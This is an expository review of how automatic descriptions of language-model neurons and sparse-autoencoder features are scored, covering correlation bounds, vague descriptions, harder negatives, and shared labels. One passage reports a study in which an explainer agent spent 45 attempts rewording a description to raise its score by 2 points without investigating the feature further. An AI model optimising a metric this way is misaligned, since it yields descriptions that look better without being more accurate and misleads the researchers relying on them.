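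Oikarinen and colleagues doubt that many real neurons have a single correct description, partly because some respond to several concepts and others to patterns that are hard to describe in words. They therefore prefer to measure how well a description matches the neuron rather than how closely it matches a reference text. A cross-prediction table is consistent with this approach because it applies the same measure of fit to more than one unit and does not need a correct description for comparison.

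The requirement that evidence could have come out differently is easiest to defend in terms of probability. A high score favors "this description fits its own unit best" over "it fits many units equally well" only to the extent that the score is more likely if the first is true. McCann proves that when two features have the same description and fire on exactly the same test texts, any detection-type score must be the same for both. But no description of the inputs could separate two such features on those texts, so the result is hardly an objection to the score. The train and ferry units are a better example because they never fire together, yet "transport" scores 0.69 for each.

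The score also mostly depends on one unit. Other units affect a standard test only when one of the random negatives happens to activate them. Partial exceptions include the baselines in which Paulo and colleagues score a feature with a random description. These baselines check that a description beats an arbitrary one, which is a much weaker requirement than beating the description of a similar feature.

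The conclusion is still slightly too strong, because a high enough score calculated from one unit can rule out a good fit to a second unit if the two are known to fire on different texts.

### When a high score makes the extra test redundant

Take three lists of values for the same texts: the activations of the described unit, $\mathbf{x}$, the activations of another unit, $\mathbf{y}$, and the activations predicted from the description, $\mathbf{d}$. Subtract the average from each list and rescale it to length 1. The correlation between two lists is then their dot product, which is also the cosine of the angle between them. Let $p=\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ be the description's score and $c=\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}$ the correlation between the units. Both $\mathbf{d}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ have a part that points along $\mathbf{x}$ and a part at right angles to it:

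$$\mathbf{d}=p\,\mathbf{x}+\sqrt{1-p^2}\;\mathbf{u},\qquad \mathbf{y}=c\,\mathbf{x}+\sqrt{1-c^2}\;\mathbf{v},$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to $\mathbf{x}$. Multiplying the two gives

$$\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{y}=pc+\sqrt{(1-p^2)(1-c^2)}\;(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}).$$

Since $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}$ is at most 1, the description's correlation with the second unit can be at most

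$$pc+\sqrt{(1-p^2)(1-c^2)}.$$

John D. Cook's *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (2019) gives the same relation as the law of cosines for triangles on a sphere. The limit works out as follows:

| Score $p$ | Units uncorrelated ($c=0$) | $c=0.3$ | $c=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

A description that scores 0.95 on its own unit can't correlate above 0.31 with a second unit that is uncorrelated with the first, so testing it against the second unit would be a waste of effort. A description that scores 0.5 could correlate up to 0.87 with the second unit, far higher than with its own.

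The extra test is redundant when the limit is below $p$. This happens exactly when

$$c<2p^2-1.$$

The score has to exceed about 0.71 for uncorrelated units. A score of 0.8 is enough for units that correlate below 0.28, and a score of 0.95 for units that correlate below about 0.8. *When is correlation transitive*, a LessWrong post, gives the same expression for the lowest correlation two variables can have if both correlate $p$ with a third. McCann warns that a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would not show that the description fits one feature better than the others with that label. If the score is a correlation, the warning applies only to features that correlate with each other at about 0.8 or more on the test texts.

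Few published neuron scores are high enough for this protection. Atkinson and Feucht report that in OpenAI's 2023 work, the neurons in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL averaged 0.147. A description with that score could in theory correlate 0.99 with a second neuron that is uncorrelated with the first. Atkinson and Feucht also report that a score of 0.718, just above the threshold for uncorrelated units, is higher than those of roughly 98.5% of the neurons.

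The limit describes the worst case, in which the description's errors line up perfectly with the other unit's activity. This would seldom happen for a unit picked at random, but a large dictionary contains many units for which it could. If several units are uncorrelated with one another, the squares of the description's correlations with them add up to at most 1, so a description with a score of $p$ can fit at most $1/p^2$ of them equally well. That is four units for a score of 0.5 and 46 for a score of 0.147. In the transport example, a score of 0.69 allows two units, and "transport" does fit two.

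The limit holds only if all three correlations come from the same texts, so a researcher must record the other units on the texts used for scoring. The scorer doesn't need to make any more predictions. Templeton and colleagues found that for 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in the preceding layers correlated above 0.3 with the feature. A description that scored 0.95 for one of these features on the same data could not correlate above 0.58 with any of those neurons. High correlations with other features in the dictionary are harder to rule out, because some of those features fire on much the same text.

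Detection scores offer no such protection, because they measure accuracy on a sample with a far higher share of activating texts than ordinary text has. Suppose a description correctly classifies 95% of activating texts and 95% of the others, and the feature is active on one ordinary text in 10,000. In ordinary text, false positives outnumber true positives by more than 500 to 1, and the correlation between prediction and activity is only about 0.04.

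### Which units to compare with

Three comparison sets are useful for feature descriptions, and random units are the easiest to beat. In one of the dictionaries that Paulo and colleagues studied, an average of 51 out of 131,000 features were active on a token, so the average feature fired on about one token in 2,600. If two such features fired independently, they would both be active on only one or two tokens in ten million. Nearly any description that captures something about its own unit will fit that unit better than it fits a random one, because the random unit is almost always inactive where the description applies. In the invented example, "transport" scores 0.69 on its own unit and −0.06 on the court unit. Passing this test shows that a description is related to its unit, but even a very vague description can pass.

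Near neighbours, the units that fire on many of the same inputs, are harder. They are the units a reader is most likely to confuse, and because their activations correlate, the limit above rarely excludes them. McCann picks them by Jaccard similarity, the number of texts that activate both features divided by the number that activate at least one. For each neighbour $g$ of a feature $f$, the tester then draws pairs of texts. One text in the pair, $t^+$, activates $f$ but not $g$, and the other, $t^-$, activates $g$ but not $f$. A language model that knows only the description of $f$ estimates how likely each text is to activate $f$. The discrimination score is the share of pairs in which it gives $t^+$ the higher estimate:

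$$S_{\text{disc}}(f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{g}\Pr\big[J(t^+)>J(t^-)\big],$$

where $k$ is the number of neighbours and $J$ is the model's estimate. A description that fits both features equally well should score about 0.5. (This requires counting ties as half, as in the AUC. The formula as it stands counts a tie as a failure.) McCann suggests eight neighbours and four pairs for each, but has not yet run the test with a language model.

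The result depends on which neighbours the dictionary contains. "Tourist attractions" might identify one feature in a small dictionary but fit dozens in a larger one that has separate features for the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel. Jaccard similarity can also be low for two features that are hard to tell apart. If one feature fires on 10,000 texts and another on 100 of those texts, their similarity is only 0.01, although the broad feature is active every time the narrow one is. When two features fire on exactly the same texts, there are no pairs to test, so a missing score should not count against the description.

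The third comparison is with generic activity, meaning patterns that many units share. Suppose many units fire more strongly on rare words. A description such as "technical terms" would then predict all of them to some extent, and could get a fair score for a unit that has no special connection with technical language. A researcher can check for this by averaging the activations of many units on each text and testing whether the description predicts its own unit better than it predicts the average. The researcher can also test whether word frequency alone predicts the unit as well as the description does.

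Researchers who study AI benchmarks face a similar problem. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that two mathematics benchmarks provide evidence of a distinct mathematical ability only if they correlate more strongly with each other than with, say, a geography quiz. Otherwise, they may only measure how well a model does on benchmarks in general. Kearns describes a study of 591 language models in which one general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in benchmark results, and finds that such dominant factors appear to be proxies for model size. A set of feature descriptions that all predicted average activity would have the same weakness.

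### What discriminant validity is not

Precision is the measure most closely related to discriminant validity, but a precise description can fit the wrong unit. "Transport" has a precision of 0.5 for the train unit, and a more precise description would solve its problem. But if another unit fired on any kind of boat, "ferries" would have perfect precision for both that unit and the ferry unit, because every passage about a ferry is also about a boat. Conversely, if a unit fired on only half of all train passages and no other unit fired on trains, "trains" would have a precision of 0.5 but would still single out its unit. Tests of precision add texts that fit the description but don't activate the unit. To test discrimination, researchers also need to know which other units those texts activate.

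Monosemanticity means that a unit responds to only one concept, so it is a property of the unit, not of its description. Hundreds of monosemantic units can share the same description. McCann treats this sharing as the reverse of polysemanticity.

In interpretability papers, "specificity" usually doesn't mean discriminant validity. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well a feature's description matched the text that activated it, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (cleanly identifies the text), for about 1,000 activations per feature. The strongest activations of their four example features matched the descriptions well, but every text activated the feature being tested, and the rating involved no other features. They found it harder to measure how reliably a feature fires on text that fits its description, and left most of that work for later. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder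 Features*, specificity is the share of non-activating tokens that the judge correctly rejects. The mean was at least 88% for every dictionary, but the non-activating tokens were chosen at random, and a judge can easily reject random tokens under most descriptions.

Causal faithfulness concerns what a unit does in the model. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tests separately whether a neuron fires on all and only the texts that refer to a concept, and whether it plays a causal part in how the model processes that concept. Even OpenAI's most confident neuron descriptions had high error rates on the firing test and little or no causal effect. Results on the two tests can also differ. Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between how well descriptions of a feature's inputs scored on fuzzing and how well other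 descriptions captured the effects of changing the feature. A description could therefore distinguish a feature's inputs from those of every neighbour even if the model made no use of the feature. A successful intervention would not settle which feature the description fits best either, because, as McCann notes, the same description may correctly predict the effect of changing any of several related features.

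## Why vague descriptions can score highly

A description can fit everything that activates its unit and also much that doesn't. The pet unit from the six-picture example fires only on the two dogs and the cat. The description "animal" fits all six pictures, so its recall is 1, the same as for the correct description, "pet". Its precision is only 0.5, because half of the pictures it fits don't activate the unit. Precision alone can't identify the correct description either, because "dog", "cat" and "pet" all have a precision of 1. Oikarinen and colleagues score the descriptions by intersection over union (IoU), which divides the number of true positives by the number of items that fit the description, activate the unit, or both. Only "pet" has an IoU of 1, while "dog" scores 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33.

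### Adding and removing labels

Oikarinen and colleagues developed two tests for scoring methods. Both start from a list of which inputs fit the correct description. The Extra Labels Test doubles the number of inputs marked as fitting by marking others at random, which imitates a description that is too general. The Missing Labels Test removes each mark with probability one half, which imitates a description that is too specific. A reliable scoring method should give a lower score after either change.

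They applied the tests to 18 scoring methods. The main result for each is the share of neurons whose score fell by more than 0.001, with every score rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A method passed if the share was above 90% in both tests, for real neurons from image and language models and also for simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. The results for real neurons include:

| Score | Fell with extra labels | Fell with missing labels |
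|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0% | 98.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 53.7% | 98.7% |
| AUC | 59.2% | 95.0% |
| Precision | 99.8% | 45.7% |
| F1 | 99.8% | 93.7% |
| Correlation | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 60.3% | 87.8% |

Only five methods passed: F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation also did best when Oikarinen and colleagues scored every neuron against every candidate description.

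The last two rows of the table use the same formula as the simulation score. This formula measures fit well when the test inputs are a random sample, but top-and-random sampling makes it behave more like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for neuron descriptions with very high simulation scores.

Random extra labels are an artificial kind of vagueness, because a real description that is too broad is wrong about related inputs, as "animal" is about the bear. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test using real broader categories instead, and the results were essentially the same. The threshold of 0.001 is a more serious limitation, because it is so low that a score can pass the tests and still change too little for anyone to notice in a sample of 50 texts.

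### A feature that fires on one token in a thousand

The scores fail mostly because features are rarely active. In the simulations, every score except recall passed the Extra Labels Test for neurons active on more than 10% of inputs, but SAE features are active far less often than that.

Take 100,000 tokens and a feature that fires on 100 of them, or 0.1%. Its description fits those 100 tokens and 900 others, 1% of the tokens in all. Nine out of ten tokens that fit the description therefore fail to activate the feature. The counts are TP = 100, FP = 900, FN = 0 and TN = 99,000, which give

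$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac12\left(\frac{100}{100}+\frac{99{,}000}{99{,}900}\right)\approx 0.995,\qquad F_1=\frac{200}{200+900}\approx 0.18.$$

For yes-or-no values, the Pearson correlation becomes

$$r=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}\approx 0.31.$$

Balanced accuracy is nearly perfect, at 0.995, because it divides the 900 false positives by the 99,900 inactive tokens. The AUC is the same, because it equals balanced accuracy when the predictions are yes or no. F1 is much lower because it leaves out the true negatives and weighs the 900 false positives against only 100 true positives.

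More generally, suppose a feature fires on a share $p$ of tokens, and its description fits all of these and $k$ times as many tokens in total. Then

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=1-\frac{(k-1)\,p}{2(1-p)},\qquad F_1=\frac{2}{k+1},\qquad r=\sqrt{\frac{1-kp}{k(1-p)}}.$$

As $p$ shrinks, balanced accuracy approaches 1 however large $k$ is. F1 doesn't depend on $p$, and the correlation approaches $1/\sqrt{k}$. In the Extra Labels Test, $k$ is 2, so balanced accuracy drops by less than 0.001 for any perfectly described neuron that fires on fewer than about 0.2% of inputs.

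For a description that fits ten times too many tokens, the formulas give:

| Feature fires on | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Correlation | Chance of no false positive among 25 random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens | 0.955 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.995 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 80% |
| 0.01% | 0.9995 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 98% |

The last column shows why top-and-random sampling hides the problem. In the example, 0.9% of all tokens are false positives, so the chance that 25 random tokens include none is $0.991^{25}\approx 0.80$. In four tests out of five, the description would make no mistakes and get a perfect score on all of these measures. If the sample included one false positive along with 25 activating tokens, the correlation would still be 0.96. A tester would need about 330 random tokens for a 95% chance of including at least one false positive. The same arithmetic applies to passages,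 using shares of passages instead of shares of tokens.

The tester could instead draw 25 tokens from those that fit the description. On average, 22 or 23 of them would not activate the feature, so the error would be obvious. But finding such tokens takes more compute, because a language model has to judge which ones fit.

### From "stop" to web development

Researchers knew about this problem early on. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe a feature from OpenAI's 2023 work that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covered every use of "stop" got a high score. They warn that this kind of failure gets worse as dictionaries grow and their features become rarer and more specific.

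Gao and colleagues found it too expensive to measure precision with GPT-4 as the scorer, so they replaced English descriptions with word patterns. Their method cuts an activating text down to the shortest ending that still activates the feature, then checks which words can be replaced with a wildcard. A program can search for these patterns without calling a language model, so precision is cheap to measure. The patterns for one feature reached a precision of 0.97 with a recall of 0.56. Such patterns can capture "don't stop", but they are much less expressive than English and would be poorly suited to a feature for, say, sarcasm.

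Public collections still contain descriptions that are too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses a feature that Neuronpedia describes as web development instructions. Texts written to match this description did not activate the feature, but texts based on a description that named the programming language Dart and some of its specific components activated it strongly. Neuronpedia described another feature as third-person singular verbs, but its trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles. *SAEExplainer* presents these two cases to show the advantages of its own method, so they are weak evidence of how common such errors are.

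### Harder negatives

One remedy is to replace the random negatives in the usual test with texts that a vague description is more likely to get wrong. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi do this in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025) by choosing non-activating sentences that are similar to the relevant text. For the "don't stop" feature, these might include sentences about bus stops or about stopping work. They found that such sentences refute descriptions more effectively and expose biases in existing methods. They also had the explainer write each description in separate components, which allows for features that respond to several things, and revise it repeatedly by exploring a tree of alternatives.

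Even moderately difficult negatives make a large difference. If the description in the example above wrongly fitted 20% of the negatives instead of 0.9%, the chance of finding no errors among 25 negatives would fall from 80% to 0.4%. However, the score would then depend on how difficult the chosen negatives were, so it would no longer estimate how the description performs on ordinary text.

### Writing texts from the description

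A tester can also avoid searching for texts that fit a description by having a language model write them. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use this approach for the first of four scores:

- **Clarity** compares the unit's activations on texts written from the description with its activations on random texts from a corpus. The score is $|2\,\mathrm{AUC}-1|$, which is 0 if the two sets of activations overlap completely and 1 if they are fully separate.
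- **Responsiveness** applies the same formula to natural texts drawn from different levels of activation. A language model rates whether each text expresses the concept clearly, partly or not at all, and the test drops the texts rated "partly".
- **Purity**, which van der Ben and colleagues also reported, uses the same ratings to check the unit's strongest activations.
- **Faithfulness** measures how far changing the unit's activation can increase the share of the model's outputs that express the concept.

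Clarity is the most direct check for vagueness. In the earlier example, only 10% of the tokens that fit the description activate the feature. If the generated texts were representative of the description, the AUC would be about 0.55 and clarity about 0.10, compared with a balanced accuracy of 0.995.

Purity can remain high when a description is too broad. Puri and colleagues found that a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" had been described as "belt". Clarity was low because texts about belts did not generally activate the feature strongly. Purity and responsiveness were high because the texts that did activate it contained the word "belt". Low purity usually indicates the opposite problem, that a unit also responds to things its description leaves out. A broad description can also lower purity, but only if the sample includes texts that fit the description and activate the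 unit weakly.

Puri and colleagues examined neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose descriptions came from a model fine-tuned to get high simulation scores. The 10% with the highest simulation scores were only marginally better than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. A high simulation score was therefore a poor guide to these other qualities, although the low purity is better evidence that the neurons have several meanings than that their descriptions are vague.

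The evidence on vagueness is clearer for SAE features. Puri and colleagues scored 1,000 random features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2b for each set of descriptions:

| Source of descriptions | Dictionary size | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puri and colleagues | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Puri and colleagues | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
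| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

Clarity is well below responsiveness and purity in every row, and it falls most in the larger dictionary. Puri and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely, which makes it harder for the explainer to name the exact one. Many SAE features had low clarity but moderate or high responsiveness and purity. Their descriptions were close to the right concept but not precise enough to produce strongly activating text.

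Generated texts don't reveal when a description is too narrow, because every text written from "dog" would activate the pet unit. They can also miss vagueness if the language model writes only about typical cases. If asked for texts about animals, it might write mostly about dogs and cats, which would activate the pet unit. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore recommend combining generated texts, which test precision, with a separate test of recall on natural texts.

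### When the feature is at fault

A description may also seem vague because the feature itself is erratic. Suppose a feature fires on some requests for harmful information and not on others, with no visible difference between them. The description "harmful requests" would then be too broad, but there might be no better one.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate the two problems by leaving the description out. They show GPT-4.1-mini 15 short texts that activate a feature and ask it to write ten more like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. This is in effect the precision a perfect description of the examples would have. In preliminary experiments, adding an automatic description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They attribute this to the descriptions sometimes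 being too general, which fits the low clarity scores in *FADE*.

The tested features came from a one-million-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 2b. Of 1,347 features with automatic interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) activated on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that activated on no more than a fifth. So most high-scoring features were reliable, but a high score did not guarantee reliability.

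Some generated texts may have failed to activate a feature because the language model imitated the examples poorly. Human judges therefore compared new texts with real activating examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. All the texts written for unrelated features got one of the two lowest ratings.

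Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries of 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for dictionaries of one million. The study excluded rare features and those that often stopped firing when the surrounding text was shortened, which together made up 79% of the sample from the largest dictionaries. Its figures therefore apply mainly to common features with simple triggers.

Feature absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity. A general feature for mathematics may fail to fire on a passage about algebra because a more specific algebra feature fires there instead. The description "mathematics" is then too broad for the general feature, because it wrongly predicts that the feature will fire on texts that activate the algebra feature.

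### More careful descriptions can score lower

If vague descriptions result from too little investigation, an explainer that runs experiments should do better. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a language-model agent that proposes several descriptions of a feature, designs experiments to test them and revises them based on the results.

In a 2026 study, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared an agent of this kind with the standard method and with human experts. They first examined descriptions of 50 features from a Gemma 2 2b dictionary. The descriptions were written with Delphi, a widely used open-source library from the research group EleutherAI. By their criteria, 19 of the 50 failed. Seven had the wrong breadth, seven described inputs when the feature was better explained by its effect on the next word, three were hard to read, and two were factually wrong.

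Their agent could write texts that should or should not activate a feature, change one element of a text at a time and look for counterexamples. For one feature, it tested sentences about music videos and found that the feature responded to recorded evidence, not to videos in general. The human experts were interpretability researchers who could test their own prompts on Neuronpedia and change the feature's activation to see what the model did. Average scores on 27 features were:

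| Method | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

The experts did almost as well as the others on the embedding score, which doesn't require a language model to apply the description. They did much worse than the others on detection and fuzzing, both of which require this.

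One feature suggests that the scorer was at least partly responsible. Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the human description, which covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", scored only 59%. Any passage containing "so far" fits both descriptions, so a scorer that applied them correctly would find at least as many activating passages with the longer one. The longer description could do worse only on non-activating passages that contain "thus far" or "to date". These would be rare among random negatives, so the scorer must have had trouble applying the longer description. Delphi's description was narrow, so a description can score highly because it is easy to apply as well as because it is vague.

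Parkhamchuk and Payne give a similar explanation for the overall result. A feature's strongest activations often show a clean pattern, but the weaker ones, which make up more than 98% of the total, are much noisier. Experts who considered the weaker activations added qualifications that confused the scorer. The agent had the opposite incentive. It spent 45 attempts rewording one description to gain 2 percentage points without investigating the feature further, and its descriptions came to resemble Delphi's.

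The study also reports weak evidence that the features themselves limit the scores. The best description from any method averaged 91.6% for the features whose activity was most concentrated on a single token and 76.7% for the least concentrated. This pattern could also arise if the scorer has trouble using complicated descriptions, even accurate ones. The study can't separate the two explanations because it covers only 27 features from one dictionary, scored by one language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It also has no independent measure to confirm that the human descriptions were more accurate overall. It does show that optimizing for detection and fuzzing scores can discourage the investigation that would make a description more precise.

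### Precise descriptions can still fit a neighbour

A better explainer and harder negatives would make descriptions like "stop" and "web development" less common, but a precise description can still fit several units. If a dictionary had three features for Dart code, texts written from the description "Dart programming language" might activate all three, and the description would get a high clarity score for each.

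Similar sentences that don't activate the feature wouldn't reveal this either. A passage about JavaScript is a good negative for one Dart feature, but it probably wouldn't activate the other two Dart features either, so the description correctly rejects it for all three. One Dart feature might fire on import statements and another on error handling, and a measure of text similarity could place those texts close together or far apart. To find texts on which the features differ, a tester has to select them by the features' activations, as in McCann's test.

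## Descriptions that fit many features at once

If a dictionary has three features for Dart code, an explainer may reasonably describe all three in the same words. McCann uses the term "descriptive collision" for cases where distinct features share a description, which may be true of each. McCann measured how often this happens in a set of human-written labels and proposed two scores that account for it.

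### 722 features with 235 labels

The labels come from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a study of how two small language models, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, carry out particular tasks. The researchers wrote short labels for the SAE features involved. McCann counted 722 labelled features and 235 distinct labels. Of these features, 129 have a unique label. The other 593, or 82.1%, share theirs with at least one other feature, and 40.3% of all labelled features share theirs with at least nine others. The label "plural nouns" applies to 101 features, "plural animate nouns" to 36 and "promotes singular verbs" to 25.

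The average label covers 3.07 features. This average understates the problem for someone who starts from a feature, because most features belong to large groups. The group sizes McCann lists imply that the average feature has a label covering about 22 features, including itself.

The labels average three words, and the people who wrote them sometimes knew more about a feature than they included in its label. Seventy features also have a note, and 39 of these notes contain qualifications such as "mostly" or "except". The notes on "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific writing, several languages, and the prediction of "are" and "were". Longer labels could have distinguished some of the 101 features from each other.

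The paper's totals don't add up. McCann gives 470 features for Gemma and 277 for Pythia, and reports one duplicate. That leaves 746 features, but the paper's total is 722. Further duplicates might explain the other 24, since Marks and colleagues found many of the same features in more than one task, but McCann doesn't say so. The discrepancy hardly affects the main result. If the 24 were real features that the count left out, the proportion with a shared label would be between 79.5% and 85.9%.

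### How many candidates a label leaves

McCann also measures how far a label narrows down which feature it refers to. Picking out one of $N$ equally likely features takes $\log_2 N$ bits of information, where each bit halves the number of candidates. For 722 features, this is 9.50 bits. If $n_a$ features have the label $a$, a reader who knows the label still needs $\log_2 n_a$ bits. The average over all features is

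$$H(F\mid A)=\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a,$$

and the information that the label provides is

$$I(F;A)=\log_2 N-H(F\mid A).$$

In this set, the labels provide 6.65 of the 9.50 bits, or 70%, and leave 2.85. Since $2^{2.85}\approx 7.2$, a reader typically has about seven candidates left. This is a geometric mean, so it is lower than the average of 22 above. The number of candidates ranges from one, for a label that only one feature has, to 101 for "plural nouns", which alone accounts for about a third of the missing bits.

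The seven candidates include only labelled features. The Gemma dictionaries that Marks and colleagues used contain about 1.28 million features (78 dictionaries of 16,384), and nobody has counted how many of those respond to plural nouns.

Researchers usually report a feature's location as well as its label. The 101 "plural nouns" features are spread over 18 sites, where a site is one component of the model at one layer. (McCann's abstract says 18 layers, but the table counts combinations of layer and component.) Each site has between five and six of these features on average, so the location removes most of the ambiguity for this label. It doesn't help with "she", because all ten features with that label are at the same site.

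### Where the labels came from

Marks and colleagues chose features for their effect on a task, and much of the work was on subject-verb agreement. In one version, the model reads "The athlete that the managers" and should prefer "like" to "likes". The researchers estimated how much each feature changed the model's preference between the two verb forms, and labelled those with the largest effects. Features chosen this way are very likely to have something to do with singular and plural, so the 82.1% is a poor estimate of how often randomly chosen features would share a label.

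Marks and colleagues acknowledge that feature labels can vary with the annotator and the task. When they asked machine learning researchers to describe features in a separate exercise, many described the topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns.

McCann expects features to share machine-written labels at least as often, because explainers see fewer examples and the usual scores don't penalize generic descriptions. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) provide a small piece of evidence against this in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*. They looked up Neuronpedia's descriptions for 140 features that tracked the quality of a summary while Gemma 3 was grading it. A small language model had described 113 of them, using 111 distinct descriptions. Only "numbers and currency" and "three" appeared twice, so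 4 of the 113 features (3.5%) shared a description.

This comparison isn't quite fair to McCann, because all the features came from one dictionary at one layer. Counting identical descriptions also misses those that differ in wording but mean nearly the same thing. Of the 140 features, 36 had descriptions about numbers or quantities, and several had descriptions about rating scales, including "ratings and scores" and "rating scales 1-10 or 1-5".

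### What detection scores leave out

McCann proves that two features with the same description and identical activity must get the same detection score, because the score depends only on the description and on which test texts activate the feature. McCann admits that identical activity is a strong assumption, but argues that something similar should hold in practice, because an expert would not give two features the same label unless they tended to fire together. The notes about algebra and scientific writing make this doubtful, since "plural nouns" features restricted to different subjects might rarely fire on the same text.

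A description can also get the same score for two features that never fire together, as "transport" did for the train and ferry units. Suppose 5% of all tokens are plural nouns. One feature fires only on plural nouns in algebra, another only on plural nouns in medical writing, and both have the description "plural nouns". A tester scores each feature on 50 tokens that activate it and 50 random tokens that don't. A scorer that applies the description correctly will accept all the activating tokens and wrongly accept about 5% of the others, so its expected accuracy is 97.5%. Both features get this score because most random tokens aren't plural nouns.

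Two features with the same label but different activity patterns may or may not get different scores. If the tester used different texts for each feature, a difference in scores would not show which feature the label fits better.

### Discrimination scoring

McCann's main proposal is the discrimination score introduced earlier. It compares the target feature with the near neighbours whose activating texts overlap most with the target's. Each comparison uses pairs of texts, in which one text activates the target but not the neighbour and the other activates the neighbour but not the target. The score is the share of pairs in which the scorer, given the target's description, ranks the target's text higher.

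In the example above, one text might be about polynomials and the other about patients. The description "plural nouns" fits both texts equally well, so its score should be about 0.5. The description "plural nouns in algebra" should score close to 1. A score well below 0.5 would mean that the description fits the neighbours better than its own feature.

However, the test would probably never make this comparison. The algebra and medical features don't fire together, so they have little or no overlap and McCann's method would choose other neighbours. A tester who wants to catch such cases should also include features with similar descriptions. McCann mentions other ways of choosing neighbours and conjectures that they would rank descriptions similarly, but hasn't tested this.

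McCann estimates that the test takes roughly 32 times as much work as a detection score. This seems too high. With the eight neighbours and four pairs per neighbour that McCann suggests, the test takes 64 judgments, while Paulo and colleagues used 200 passages per feature in one of their detection experiments. Reusing texts that activate the target and none of its neighbours in all eight comparisons could reduce the total to 36 judgments. Finding the neighbours requires only the recorded activations and no judgments. For a dictionary of 131,000 features, 64 judgments each would still come to 8.4 million.

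A score from 32 pairs is only rough. If the pairs are independent, a description that doesn't discriminate at all would score between about 0.33 and 0.67 in 95% of tests. Results for single neighbours, with four pairs each, are much less reliable. Guessing gets all four pairs right one time in 16, so there is a 40% chance that it will do so for at least one of eight neighbours.

The average can also hide the failure that matters most. A description that separates its feature perfectly from seven neighbours but not at all from the eighth scores 0.94, yet it doesn't identify the feature. A tester should therefore report the worst neighbour's score as well as the average, and use more than four pairs to measure that score.

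At least 66 of the 722 features in McCann's set have labels that are unsuitable for the test as they stand. These labels describe what a feature makes the model more likely to write next, such as "promotes plural verbs", so a scorer would have to guess which texts activate the feature.

### Dividing by the number of features with the same label

McCann's cheaper alternative needs no further judgments. It divides the detection score by the number of features that have the same description:

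$$S_{\text{adj}}(f)=\frac{S_{\text{det}}(f)}{|C(f)|},$$

where $C(f)$ is the set of features with exactly the same description as $f$, including $f$ itself. A "plural nouns" feature with a detection score of 0.95 would end up with about 0.009.

Dividing a feature's score by the number of features that share its label fails when labels with the same meaning are worded differently. If an explainer called one feature "plural nouns" and the next "nouns in the plural", both would keep their full scores. The human labels already vary in this way. "Promotes plural verbs" covers 18 features, "predicts plural verbs" 14 and "promotes plural verb forms" 9. If these mean the same thing, each of the 41 features should have its score divided by 41, but the formula divides by 18, 14 or 9. In the set that Haldar and colleagues examined, 109 of the 113 features with descriptions would keep their full score,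 including nearly all of those about numbers.

The adjusted score also depends on how many features someone has labelled. Adding a second model to the collection could halve a feature's score without any change to the feature, its description or its activations. Grouping labels by meaning would solve the rewording problem but not this one, and someone would have to decide how similar two labels must be to count as the same.

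### Work since May 2026

As of early December 2026, neither McCann nor anyone else appears to have published results for the discrimination score. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite the idea in their survey but don't apply the test. Meng and colleagues cite McCann on the problem that descriptions may not discriminate enough between features, but they score their own descriptions by agreement with Neuronpedia's, so two features with the same Neuronpedia description could both pass with the same text.

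Two other papers from 2026 describe different tests in terms of discrimination. *SAEExplainer* has a language model write texts that should activate a feature strongly and others that should activate it weakly, then compares the average peak activations. A large difference is good evidence that the description is accurate, but the test measures only one feature, so it would miss a neighbouring feature that shows the same difference on the same texts.

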